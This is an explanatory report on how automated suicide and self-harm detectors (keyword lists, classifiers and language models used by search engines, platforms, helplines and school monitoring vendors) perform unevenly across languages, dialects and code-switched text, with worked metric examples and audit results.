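# Language Gaps in Automated Detection of Suicide and Self-Harm Risk

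## How automated crisis detection works and how language gaps arise

Automated crisis detection uses software to find signs of suicide or self-harm risk in what people type, post or search for. These signs may point to suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to a plan. They may also point to self-harm, which means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without intent to die. When a detector finds a sign, it flags the message or search as possibly showing risk. The response ranges from a helpline number on the screen to a police visit.

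Most published detectors work on English. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* (Gil Arias, Blandón Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies, of which 23 used only English material, one used Thai, and one used Arabic and English. The review included only articles written in English or Spanish, so it probably missed some work on other languages. A coverage gap is the difference in how well a detector works for people at equal risk who write in different languages or varieties.

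### Where detectors run and what a flag sets off

The lightest response is to show a helpline, as search engines do. Stamos (2026), in *Suicide and Self-Harm*, a Stanford lecture, dates the practice to 2010, when Google began showing the US suicide lifeline above the results of certain searches. Some chatbots do much the same. Anthropic runs a small detection model alongside conversations with its chatbot Claude, and when the model flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with helplines for their country. The model also flags fiction about suicide, which does little harm when the only result is a banner.

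Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may remove descriptive posts about suicide or mark them as sensitive, according to its *Suicide prevention*. When a post suggests a credible risk of suicide, the company alerts the emergency services, and Meta (2026) counted more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year. In July 2026 it also began to alert parents whose teenagers' chats with its AI assistant suggest risk. Staff check every flagged chat first and send the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts started in four mainly English-speaking countries, the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and are due to reach the rest of the world by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar process for adults, in which software flags a conversation, trained reviewers look at it, and a friend or relative whom the user chose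 in advance gets a short notice without the transcript.

Helplines use detectors to decide whom to answer first. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes one used at a large American provider of online mental health care. Crisis messages waited more than nine hours on average before the detector was introduced, and the daily median wait afterwards was between 8 and 13 minutes. Staff still read unflagged messages as part of their normal work, so people the detector missed only waited longer. On a social platform with billions of posts, staff may never read an unflagged message.

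American schools go furthest in monitoring individuals. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes the process at Gaggle, a company whose software covers about six million students. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school accounts and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter is serious. If the danger looks imminent, the reviewers phone the school, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police for a welfare check. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) found 14 such companies, of which ten reported using AI to flag students and only six reported having a human review team. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported that in one Florida district, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations.

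### Keyword lists, classifiers and language models

The invented message "I don't see the point of being here anymore" could express suicidal ideation, or it could come from someone bored at an evening class.

The simplest detector is a keyword list, a fixed set of words and phrases that raise a flag when they appear. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* recounts how the American text helpline started in 2013 with 50 words, which its staff picked mostly by instinct. Such a list would miss the invented message, which contains neither "suicide" nor "die". Someone could add "the point of being here", but the list would still miss "what's the point of sticking around". Lists also flag the wrong people. Crisis Text Line's list put a texter who wrote that they were *not* suicidal at the top of the queue because the message contained the word "suicidal". However, a list needs no training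 data, and anyone who speaks the language can read it and see what is missing.

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a risk score or a category. Facebook (2018) explained an early one, though it has since marked the explanation as possibly out of date. Facebook had found that people used the same words when joking about homework as when they were serious. So it collected posts that friends had reported, along with its reviewers' decisions on them, and cut the texts into chunks of varying length. A chunk that appeared much more often in posts expressing suicidal thoughts got a positive weight, and a chunk more common in the other posts got a negative one. Suppose that in such a model "the point" weighs 0.2, "being here" 0.3 and "anymore" 0.2, and the other chunks in a message weigh nothing. A message containing all three phrases then scores 0.7.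 The classifier flags texts that score above a set threshold, so it would flag this message if the threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.8.

Facebook's system also used signals such as the hour of the day and the comments under a post. A friend's comment asking "Are you OK?" is good evidence that something is wrong, but interpreting comments also depends on the language they are written in. Crisis Text Line also moved from its list to a classifier. It had to build its own because the ready-made tools were designed for formal prose, which is not how texters write. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the classifier gave 52% fewer false alarms than the list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

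The third kind is a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, with written instructions for judging a text. It needs no training for the task. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions of six kinds of crisis, plus a "no crisis" option, and asked for one label and a brief explanation. For the invented message, a model might return "suicidal ideation" and explain that the writer doubts the point of being alive. If it also has the previous message, about the evening class, it might return "no crisis". The detector has no numerical threshold unless the developer asks for a score, so how readily it flags a message depends on the wording of the instructions.

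Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the labels of three models with those of four human experts on 206 messages, then used the model that agreed best with the experts to label 2,046 more. They then had five models reply to those messages as chatbots would. All five dealt poorly with indirect or ambiguous signs of risk, which are much like those in the invented message. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence of which messages are hard than of how well today's best systems perform.

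Many working systems combine several detection methods. Swaminathan and colleagues built one that checks each message against a word list, runs a classifier on the matches, and shows a crisis specialist the messages that the classifier flags.

### How to measure a detector

Four measures recur in any assessment of a detector. Prevalence is the share of all messages that truly show risk. Recall is the share of those risky messages that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that truly show risk. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

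F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, though some authors give it from 0 to 100.

In this invented example, two languages each have 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% indicate suicide or self-harm risk. The detector wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages in each language. The only difference is recall, which is 0.85 in language A and 0.45 in language B.

| | Language A | Language B |
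|---|---|---|
| Messages that show risk | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 850 | 450 |
| Missed | 150 | 550 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| All flags | 2,830 | 2,430 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Precision | about 30% | about 19% |
| F1 | about 0.44 | about 0.26 |

The detector misses 400 more risky messages a day in language B. Someone who tracked only the number of flags would hardly notice, because messages in language B produce just 14% fewer flags. They might conclude that its speakers are in slightly less distress.

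Precision looks poor even in language A because risky messages are rare. With 99 harmless messages for every risky one, a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than true detections. Real prevalence can be even lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, the detector for language A would find 42 or 43 of the 50 risky messages and raise 1,999 false alarms, a precision of about 2%.

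Research data sets often contain a much higher share of suicidal posts than daily traffic does. Gil Arias and colleagues reviewed one study that used 232,074 Reddit posts, exactly half of them suicidal. On an evenly split data set, the invented detector for language A would reach an F1 of about 0.91, compared with 0.44 in daily traffic. Published F1 scores in the nineties are common in this field, but it is hard to judge from them what a crisis team would face unless the prevalence in the data set is known. For the same reason, F1 scores from different data sets cannot be used to determine which language a detector serves better.

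The system of Swaminathan and colleagues shows how using detectors in sequence can help with low prevalence. Only 0.55% of its 102,471 test messages were true crises, a category that also included domestic violence and thoughts of killing others. A word list first narrowed the messages to 9,795, of which about one in eighteen was a crisis, so the classifier worked on a set with a much higher proportion of crises. The whole system reached a recall of 0.975 and a precision of 0.66, with a threshold of only 0.01. A low threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so it suits a team that fears a miss more than a false alarm. F1 doesn't reflect that preference because it weights recall and precision equally, even though leaving a person in crisis unanswered is worse than showing an unneeded banner.

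Even in English, models can miss many of the cases they are meant to detect. The model in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, built for an American crisis chat service, had a false-negative rate of about 38% and a false-positive rate of about 7%.

### Where a language gap can enter

A language gap can arise before any model runs if nobody has written a word list for the language. The school tool from GoGuardian (2025) supports English and Spanish, and *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* reports the same two languages for Bark, another large provider. American classrooms contain many others. Even English lists are incomplete. Clinical experts compiled the list used by Swaminathan and colleagues by hand, in their own working language. When the researchers reviewed their system's misses, they found four crisis messages that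 the list had filtered out because it lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". A table in the same paper gives the number of crises filtered out by the list as 28.

Language gaps can also come from uneven training data. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or few labelled examples, however many people speak it. Facebook acknowledged that it had more training data for some languages than for others. It tried to compensate by representing words of similar meaning in different languages in similar ways, so that examples in one language could help with another. The way it gathered examples may have widened the difference, because they came from friends' reports and reviewers' decisions, and there would be few examples in a language with few reports or few reviewers.

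The labels on a classifier's training examples can be wrong. If the people who label them learned the language at school, or come from another region, they may take an idiom literally or miss a familiar way of hinting at despair. The classifier then learns their mistakes, and a test labeled by the same people will not reveal them. Experts also disagree on some cases. Clinicians who rated chatbot replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

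Developers who lack data in a language often translate, but translation can lose signs of suicide risk that no later stage can recover. For example, the invented message might be translated into another language and back as "I see no reason to stay here." That sentence is grammatical and close in meaning, but it could be read as a complaint about a place, such as a hotel.

Thresholds cause a less obvious kind of gap. A classifier may rank messages correctly in two languages but give lower scores in the one it has seen less of. Equally worrying messages might then score 0.7 in English and 0.4 in the other language, so a threshold of 0.5, chosen using English messages, would flag the first and miss the second. This problem is relatively easy to fix if someone has tested the second language separately.

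Finally, the flag has to reach somebody who can act on it. A reviewer who cannot read the message has to rely on machine translation or guess. Stamos asks whether a country has a trustworthy local organisation that can take referrals from a platform, and whether a report to the police there might end in an arrest instead of a wellness check. The helpline network behind Anthropic's banner covers more than 170 countries, but not necessarily every language spoken in them. A Tamil speaker in London who follows the link to a British helpline may find nobody there who speaks Tamil.

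When these stages run in sequence, their losses compound. To use invented figures again, if a word list, a classifier and a reviewer each pass on 80% of the true cases they receive, only 51% get through all three, and about half the people at risk may get no response.

### Languages, dialects, creoles, code-switching and slang

Much of what people write does not fit neatly into one language, so asking a vendor which languages its system supports may not be enough.

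A language, in the everyday sense, has its own vocabulary and grammar, and usually a name and a written standard. An English word list would not match any word in "Estoy cansada", which is Spanish for "I am tired". A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language. In African American English, "he be working late" means that he usually works late, a distinction standard English does not mark on the verb. The boundary between a dialect and a separate language is partly political, and a product that lists "Arabic" as a single language may cover some of its spoken varieties far better than others.

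A creole is a full language that grew out of contact between other languages and has its own grammar and native speakers. Most Haitian Creole vocabulary comes from French, but "I like music" is "Mwen renmen mizik" in Haitian Creole and "J'aime la musique" in French. A French reader may recognise "mizik", but software for French will not reliably process the Haitian Creole sentence.

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, as in "I'm going to the store, ¿quieres algo?" Software that assigns each message to a single language and applies that language's detector will treat the half in the other language as noise. Slang is informal vocabulary that marks a group or generation and changes quickly, such as "slaps" in "that song slaps," which means the song is good. Every language and dialect has slang, so one message can easily be in a dialect, contain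 slang and switch languages halfway.

### Missed distress and false alarms

The worked example used the same false alarm rate for both languages. In practice the rates may differ too, because a detector that does not fit a language variety can misclassify ordinary speech as well as expressions of distress. For example, people often say "I'm dead" to mean that something is funny, and a system trained on too few examples of that use may flag it. If the detector wrongly flagged 6% of harmless messages in language B instead of 2%, it would raise 5,940 false alarms a day and its precision would fall to about 7%. It would still miss 550 risky messages, so speakers of language B would face unnecessary interventions as well as missed crises.

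False alarms already affect English speakers. Over ten months, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in schools in Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye reports that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". An Oklahoma teenager told Bryan and Lurye that after she learned of the monitoring, she stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Students who expect to be flagged may also stop searching for help.

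No one has measured whether the software used in schools works less well for speakers of other varieties. O'Daffer and colleagues list higher false-positive rates for Black students among the technology's potential harms, and the counsellors' body NBCC (2025) warns that students still learning English are more likely to be misidentified. Both warnings are plausible, but neither includes a measured rate. There is even less evidence about missed cases, because the software logs nothing for a student it overlooks, whereas a false alarm comes to someone's attention when the student is sent to the principal's office. An essay in Time pointed out that no study had examined how many students at risk of suicide these programs fail to flag, in any language.

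## Keyword lists and what happens when they are translated

A keyword list is the easiest detector to adapt to another language, since anyone with a dictionary can translate fifty phrases in an afternoon. The translated list often looks complete but works badly. An English list depends on features of English spelling and grammar that its builders may not have noticed, and speakers of other languages often express despair in phrases that a translator would not find in a dictionary. Outsiders can rarely read a company's list, so several research teams have instead typed searches into Google in many languages and checked whether a helpline appeared.

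### How a list matches text

Clinicians, helpline staff or moderators usually write the keyword list from phrases they have seen, and engineers may add popular searches or wording from old cases. The software typically converts each message to lower case, removes punctuation and splits the text into words at the spaces. It then compares the result with every entry and flags the message if one matches.

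Suppose a company wants to find customers who are tired, and its list contains "tired" and "I want to go home". The software converts the message "So TIRED today!!" to "so tired today", which matches "tired". If it looks for those letters anywhere in the text, it will also flag "my dad retired in May". If it accepts only whole words, it will avoid that error but miss "tiredness". Engineers can reduce words to a stem or add the missing forms by hand. In English this is a fairly small job, because most words have only a few forms.

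Longer entries cause fewer false alarms but miss more variations in wording. The entry "I want to go home" matches neither "I wanna go home" nor "I just want to go home". Writers who respell words to avoid a filter make matching harder still.

### The same list in other languages

A Spanish dictionary gives "cansado" for "tired", but that is only the masculine singular. A woman would write "cansada", and there are two plurals. Shortening the entry to "cans" and searching for those letters anywhere would catch all four forms, as well as "me canso" ("I get tired") and "cansancio" ("tiredness"), but it would also flag "descanso", which means a rest or a break. Word order can vary too. "Quiero irme a casa" and "me quiero ir a casa" both mean "I want to go home", and a list with only one of them misses the other. Turkish can add tense and person to the word itself. "I was tired" is "yorgundum"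 and "we are tired" is "yorgunuz", so a whole-word search for the dictionary form, "yorgun", finds neither.

German joins words into compounds, so a whole-word search for "müde" ("tired") misses both "todmüde" and "lebensmüde". "Todmüde" is literally "death-tired" but only means exhausted. "Lebensmüde" is literally "life-tired" and means weary of life, although Germans also use it to tease someone who is being reckless. A translated list that searches for "Tod" ("death") inside longer words would therefore flag "todmüde", which is harmless, and miss "lebensmüde".

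Japanese, Chinese and Thai writers do not normally put spaces between words, so the software cannot split a message into words at the spaces. Searching for a keyword's characters anywhere in the text can produce false matches. For example, a search for 京都 (Kyoto) also matches 東京都 (the Tokyo metropolis). A program called a segmenter can estimate where words begin and end, but one trained on edited prose may work poorly on teenagers' messages.

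Many languages also have several ways to write one word. A Japanese speaker can write "tired" with a Chinese character, as 疲れた, or phonetically, as つかれた. Hindi speakers use the Devanagari script but also type Hindi in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. A man who is worn out might write थक गया, "thak gaya" or "thak gya", and a woman would use a different ending. Suppose, conservatively, that each English phrase has two gendered forms in Hindi, and that each form has one Devanagari spelling and three common Latin spellings. Each phrase then needs eight Hindi entries, and a list of 50 phrases grows to 400, not counting idioms.

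### Distress without a word for death

Idioms are the hardest part, because no grammatical rule can generate them. For example, in *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, a 2021 article in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues wanted Spanish equivalents for ten English searches. One was "everything seems overwhelming and pointless", which came from research on people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

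The literal Spanish translation is "todo parece agobiante y sin sentido". Native speakers told the team that it sounded unnatural and that people would be unlikely to type it. The team considered several more natural phrases, including "ya no puedo más" ("I can't anymore") and others about life having lost its meaning or having no strength left. They chose "me quedé sin esperanzas", roughly "I've run out of hope", as the closest in feeling.

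None of these phrases contains a word for death or suicide. A translator working from an English list would probably have entered the literal version, and anyone checking the list later would have thought the phrase was covered, even though the entry almost never matched anything. Adding the natural phrases would create false positives. A list that included "ya no puedo más" would flag many people who say it at the end of a run or a large meal.

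### Google's helpline box, 2017 and 2021

Google does not disclose how it decides when to show its helpline box, so *Equal access to online information?* (Scherr, Haim and Arendt, 2019) tested this with virtual agents, programs that imitate a person using a browser. Each agent ran on an Amazon server in the country under study. It opened a browser with no cookies or history, went to the local version of Google, typed a search and recorded whether the box appeared.

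The agents used three sets of searches: help-seeking phrases such as "how to overcome a suicidal crisis", harmful searches such as questions about how to die, and neutral words as a control. The neutral words never produced the box. For the international comparison, local suicide experts suggested additional terms, and they and native speakers translated the terms into each country's main language.

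In July 2017 the agents made almost 1.2 million searches in 11 countries. The box appeared after 92% of harmful searches in the US, the UK, Ireland and Australia. The rate was 36% in Japan, 22% in Germany, 20% in Brazil and South Korea and 11% in India, and the box never appeared in Canada or Singapore. It appeared less often after searches for help, with rates of 55% to 64% in the first four countries, 13% in Germany and zero in the other six.

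Differences between countries could have many causes, such as local law or a shortage of helplines, so the team also compared languages within India and Singapore. In India, the box appeared after 91% of harmful searches in English, 10% in Hindi and none in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers. In Singapore, it appeared after 92% of those in English and none in Mandarin. A shortage of helplines in India cannot explain the differences between languages there, though a shortage of helplines that answer in Telugu might explain part of them.

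Scherr, Arendt and Haim, in *Algorithms without frontiers?*, repeated the work in March and early April 2021, with 1.6 million searches in 17 countries and 16 languages. Google had improved a great deal. The rate for harmful searches had risen by 68 percentage points in Germany, 72 in South Korea and 56 in Japan, to about 90% in all three. Brazil gained only 7 points. The rate was 17% in Italy, which was new to the study, and 100% in France. The box never appeared in Bahrain, South Africa or Sweden, although Sweden was among the 14 countries on Google's original list in 2010.

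The comparison within countries shows the language gap most clearly. The figures are the percentage of searches that produced the box.

| Country and language | Harmful, 2017 | Harmful, 2021 | Help-seeking, 2017 | Help-seeking, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, English | 92 | 100 | 61 | 68 |
| US, Spanish | not tested | 94 | not tested | 25 |
| Canada, English | 0 | 100 | 0 | 69 |
| Canada, French | not tested | 99 | not tested | 62 |
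| India, English | 91 | 100 | 57 | 68 |
| India, Hindi | 10 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| India, Telugu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore, English | 92 | 100 | 47 | 69 |
| Singapore, Mandarin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hong Kong, English | not tested | 92 | not tested | 32 |
| Hong Kong, Cantonese and Mandarin | not tested | 0 | not tested | 0 |

In the United States, Spanish searches brought up the box less often than English ones, and most of the difference was in searches for help. Someone who asked in English how to overcome suicidal thoughts was 2.7 times as likely to see the box as someone who asked in Spanish. French searches in Canada did nearly as well as English ones, so Google could serve a second language when it made the effort.

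Scherr and colleagues could not tell whether Google had left some terms out of its other languages or had translated them badly, and the company did not answer their questions. In an earlier study, the same team found that the box disappeared when someone added a celebrity's name to a search for "suicide". This would not happen if Google showed the box for every search containing "suicide", so it was probably matching whole searches or deliberately excluding those that looked like interest in the news.

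The 2021 figures need some care. In mid-March, 69% of English help-seeking searches from Canada produced the box. About two weeks later, with the same set-up, only 37% did, and rates in the UK, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and India were similar to that lower figure. The US rate did not change. The paper does not explain the drop, which is nearly as large as the gap between English and Spanish in the US. It does acknowledge that translation may account for some of the differences, because a search that clearly signals a crisis in one language can be vaguer in another. The zeros for Telugu and Mandarin are much harder to explain in these ways, since they held for every term in both years.

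There is little evidence on how much a missing box matters. Google reported in 2010 that calls to the US lifeline had risen by 9% after it introduced the box, and Scherr and colleagues found hardly any other evidence.

### Four platforms, and three search engines

The virtual agents tested only Google's search page. *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms*, an informal comparison by the Stanford Internet Observatory, probably from 2020 or 2021, also covered YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Observatory staff searched by hand for "suicide", "I want to kill myself" and "I want to die" in nine languages. For Google and YouTube, they used a private browser window and changed the language and country settings. On Facebook they used their own accounts, and on Instagram they mainly looked at hashtags.

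Google showed help most often and YouTube, which Google owns, least often. Facebook offered help for at least one of the three terms in every language except Arabic. Instagram covered the whole screen with a support message for certain searches in six of the languages. Arabic had the fewest help messages, followed by Russian.

The Spanish results look very much like the product of an incomplete keyword list. On Google, "suicidio" produced a help message when the country was set to Spain, but not when it was set to the US, Mexico or Argentina. Yet the other two Spanish phrases produced the American helpline's number when the country was set to the US. That helpline already had Spanish-speaking staff and a Spanish website, so Google had a service to refer people to and lacked only a trigger for the most obvious word.

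For Arabic, the team found no help message on any platform in any of the countries they tried. They drew no conclusion from this because Arabic varies so much from country to country that people there may type different terms from the ones the team used. More help messages appeared for traditional Chinese characters than for simplified ones. The team suspected this was because Taiwan uses traditional characters, while mainland China, which mostly uses simplified ones, bans all four platforms. The team tried three terms per language by hand on a few accounts, so the comparison is useful for revealing gaps but not for reliably estimating how often they occur.

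Borge and colleagues ran their ten searches in March 2021 on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. For the Spanish searches, they set each site's language to Spanish, as native speakers in the US said they did. Helpline information appeared for 16 of the 30 English searches (53%) and 4 of the 30 Spanish ones (13%). The only search that named neither suicide nor a method, about everything seeming overwhelming and pointless, produced no helpline in either language on any engine. The researchers concluded that the search engines probably relied on simple keyword matching.

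Their figures seem to conflict with those of Scherr and colleagues, whose agents saw the box after 94% of harmful Spanish searches on Google in the US that same month. The three engines together showed a helpline for only four Spanish searches, so Google showed one for at most four of its ten. The choice of searches probably explains most of the difference. Six of the ten were about specific methods, and such searches produced a helpline much less often than general ones in the same study. An audit's result can depend as much on its search terms as on the language, which is a good reason to publish the terms, as both teams did.

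One result favoured Spanish. Spanish searches led to a smaller share of pages that encouraged suicide or discussed ways to die, by 18 percentage points on Bing and 15 on DuckDuckGo. One suggested explanation is simply that there is less Spanish content online. However, the relevant Spanish pages were less likely to carry any support information of their own.

### Search since 2021

No one appears to have repeated these helpline-box audits since 2021, so outsiders do not know whether a search in Telugu or Mandarin produces the box today. Google has since added an AI-written summary, called AI Overview, above many of its results, and a chatbot-like search called AI Mode.

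In *Sources of Truth*, the closest thing to a new multilingual audit, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked AI Overview, ChatGPT and Perplexity three questions in seven languages in June and July 2026. The questions were about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts, diagnosing depression, and finding trustworthy information. AI Overview cited no sources in 30% of its Hindi responses. ChatGPT cited none in 33% of its responses in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of those in Japanese. Perplexity cited about the same number of sources in every language.

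Spanish answers mostly pointed to Spanish pages on US government sites, which may suit someone in Texas better than someone in Peru. But the annotators all worked in the US, which may have affected what they saw. The study pooled the three questions and did not count helpline boxes. Its crisis question asked for help outright, so the answers cannot show whether the products recognise distress that a person only hints at. Another audit, *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), covers English, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. Its 12 topics include depression but not suicide.

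The best recent figures on detecting hints come from a US test reported in Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), in which testers used accounts set up as children's. AI Overview responded appropriately to 71% of explicit suicidal statements, but to only about half of indirect ones such as "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore". AI Mode gave a hotline or a medical referral in 96% of cases. In Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), a Google spokesperson called the queries ambiguous and contrived and said the company could not reproduce the findings. But crisis detectors have to cope with ambiguous wording, and AI Mode's score shows that Google already has technology that can do so in English. A team with Hindi-speaking testers could find out fairly quickly whether it does as well in Hindi.

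### What lists are good for

A keyword list costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. If a Spanish speaker finds that "suicidio" produces no helpline, somebody can add the word that afternoon and check that it works. A local helpline can also review the list and remove phrases that nobody in its region would say. AI systems are harder to check because their responses vary. Common Sense Media found that the same disclosure could produce a hotline, a set of links or nothing.

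Keyword lists suit search engines particularly well because a false alarm does little harm. Scherr and colleagues argue that showing many unneeded help boxes is less serious than missing one person at risk. On that reasoning, Google could add "ya no puedo más" to its list and accept that some people who are only tired from running will see a helpline number.

In schools, a false alarm can lead to a call to a student's parents or a police visit, so a looser list does much more harm. A stricter list misses students, and some students learn to get around it. Fortune (2025) quoted a school counsellor who thought Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm but added that "students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged."

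School software no longer relies on keyword lists alone. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) explained that it combined keywords with machine learning. Its reviewers had labelled the training examples, about 45 million items in a typical set, and the company tested each new model on another 25 million. When the senators asked how it checked for bias, Gaggle answered that its algorithm receives only anonymous text, with no information about a student's race or income. Anonymity does not prevent bias by language, because the language is in the text itself. However, Gaggle could sort its test items by language and compare the error rates without knowing anything about the students.

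*Lightspeed Alert™ Adds Spanish Language Capabilities*, an announcement from the vendor Lightspeed Systems, reports that 15% of American schoolchildren speak Spanish at home, and that the share is 31% in California and 29% in Texas. Some of them will write in Spanish on a school laptop, perhaps especially in private messages. The company trained its models on native Spanish instead of translations, which is the right approach if the problem is phrases that no translator would think of. The announcement gives no error rates for English or Spanish.

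Lightspeed's reviewers may still depend on translation. According to Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert™ Adds Spanish Capabilities and Expanded Categories*, the product translates all Spanish alerts for its safety specialists. A model might correctly flag "ya no puedo más", but a reviewer who reads the translation "I can't anymore" might decide that the student was complaining about homework. GoGuardian and Bark also cover English and Spanish, and none of the three companies advertises support for Arabic or Haitian Creole.

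There is little independent evidence, even for English. Education Week (2021) reported that Gaggle said it had saved 1,408 lives in a year. The company based that number on reports from school districts and on flagged content containing a clear suicide plan, so it partly counts alerts rather than outcomes. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a privacy think tank, warned that monitoring without strong safeguards would probably harm already vulnerable students most. The Knight Institute, which litigates over free speech, cites Associated Press reporting that no independent research has confirmed the companies' claims of saving thousands of lives. It adds that the companies usually keep data on the accuracy of alerts to themselves.

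A school district could still learn a good deal by running its own test. It could ask Spanish-speaking counsellors and parents how local teenagers would say they can't go on, type thirty of those phrases into a test account, and count the alerts. It should also test thirty harmless sentences that use the same words, and an English set of both kinds for comparison. Sixty sentences per language are too few to estimate alert rates precisely, but they are enough to reveal a gap as large as the one Borge and colleagues found. The district should warn the vendor's reviewers beforehand, so that nobody sends the police in response to a test message.

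## Training a classifier on data from the language itself

A classifier can learn to recognise phrases like "ya no puedo más" without anyone listing them, if its training examples contain enough of them. Such examples are scarce in most languages, so a developer has to collect and label them. How they do that affects what the detector can recognise and what its published score means.

### What data exists

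Nearly all the studies that Gil Arias and colleagues reviewed used only English. India produced about 30% of the studies, more than any other country, but none of the Indian studies used an Indian language. *Categorizing and assessing aspects of suicidal ideation detection approaches* (Nikmehr, Bilbao-Jayo and Almeida, 2025) covered 92 studies but accepted only papers written in English, so it too may have missed work on other languages.

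Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data*, looked for data in other languages and found 108 data sets in 25 languages, most of them from Twitter. Chinese had 25, Arabic 11 and Spanish 10, and the list includes no sub-Saharan African language. The data sets cover all mental disorders, with more on depression than on suicide. Anyone can download 23 of them. For more than half, the original papers do not explain whether or how others can get the data. According to *Mental Health Disorder Detection beyond Social Media* (2026), data from clinics and other sources outside social media is also mostly in English and mostly about depression.

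A typical non-English suicide data set contains a few thousand tweets, often with no sign that a clinician labelled them. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) uses four such sets, ranging from 1,068 tweets in Spanish to 14,576 in Arabic, and lists only the Portuguese one as having expert labels. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) lists two Arabic depression sets labelled by medical experts, but both are inaccessible.

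The supply of training data is improving in some languages. Woldegiorgis, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, released what they describe as the first public suicide data set in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, with 5,428 posts from Facebook and Telegram. Buyanov, Yaskova and colleagues (2025), in *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal*, published more than 50,000 labelled Russian texts, including some with signs that point away from suicide. There is also new data in Turkish and Bangla. The Southeast Asian sets in the survey by Bucur and colleagues are in Thai, Indonesian and Filipino; the newest date from 2024, and later ones are hard to find.

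### Where the text comes from

Public posts are the easiest source to collect, but they cover only what people are willing to write in public, which varies by culture. Bucur and colleagues cite research showing that people who speak English as a second language tend to use their native language for more intimate posts on social media, and that those posts are more often negative. A detector applied only to a bilingual person's English posts may therefore miss their more negative posts.

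A classifier trained on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, may learn how people write on Weibo as much as how Chinese speakers express distress. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.8 million Weibo posts and compared them with a similar English set from Twitter. The differences between the two platforms were often larger than the differences between mental disorders.

Helpline chats are closer to the setting in which a helpline would use the detector. They also include the counsellor's questions, which often lead people to say clearly what they had only hinted at. However, helplines can rarely share such private chats, so other teams cannot check the labels or reuse the data. The people seeking support in these chats have also already asked for help, so the chats are a poor guide to the writing of a teenager who has told nobody.

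### Who labels it, and what counts as risk

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, labelled their data with particular care. They used chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to age 25, and rated them on the Columbia scale, a standard clinical tool that ranges from a wish to be dead to an actual suicide attempt. Three raters first practised together on 50 conversations from outside the study. They then rated the study conversations separately, met between sessions to keep their standards consistent, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

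Few teams have the resources to do this. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a lecturer and four undergraduates in computer science labelled 2,499 English Reddit posts, using criteria that psychology experts had validated. Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram, who built the Turkish set with three annotators, point out that many studies do no labelling of their own and reuse existing labels without checking how reliable they are.

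Definitions of risk also differ. On the Columbia scale, a wish not to wake up in the morning counts as suicidal ideation. The coders for *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) looked for overt intention, past attempts or concrete plans, so they might well not have counted the same wish. Labels from clinicians do not remove the ambiguity. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined an English dataset built from hospital notes, in which a single annotator had labelled each case. They found the same label on notes that differed in how certain the clinician was and in whether the risk was past or present.

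Researchers usually report how well annotators agreed as a kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In the Amharic set, annotators agreed on about 97% of posts. Because 37% of the posts were suicidal, people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 54% of the time (0.37² + 0.63²). Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the annotators covered:

kappa = (0.97 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.93

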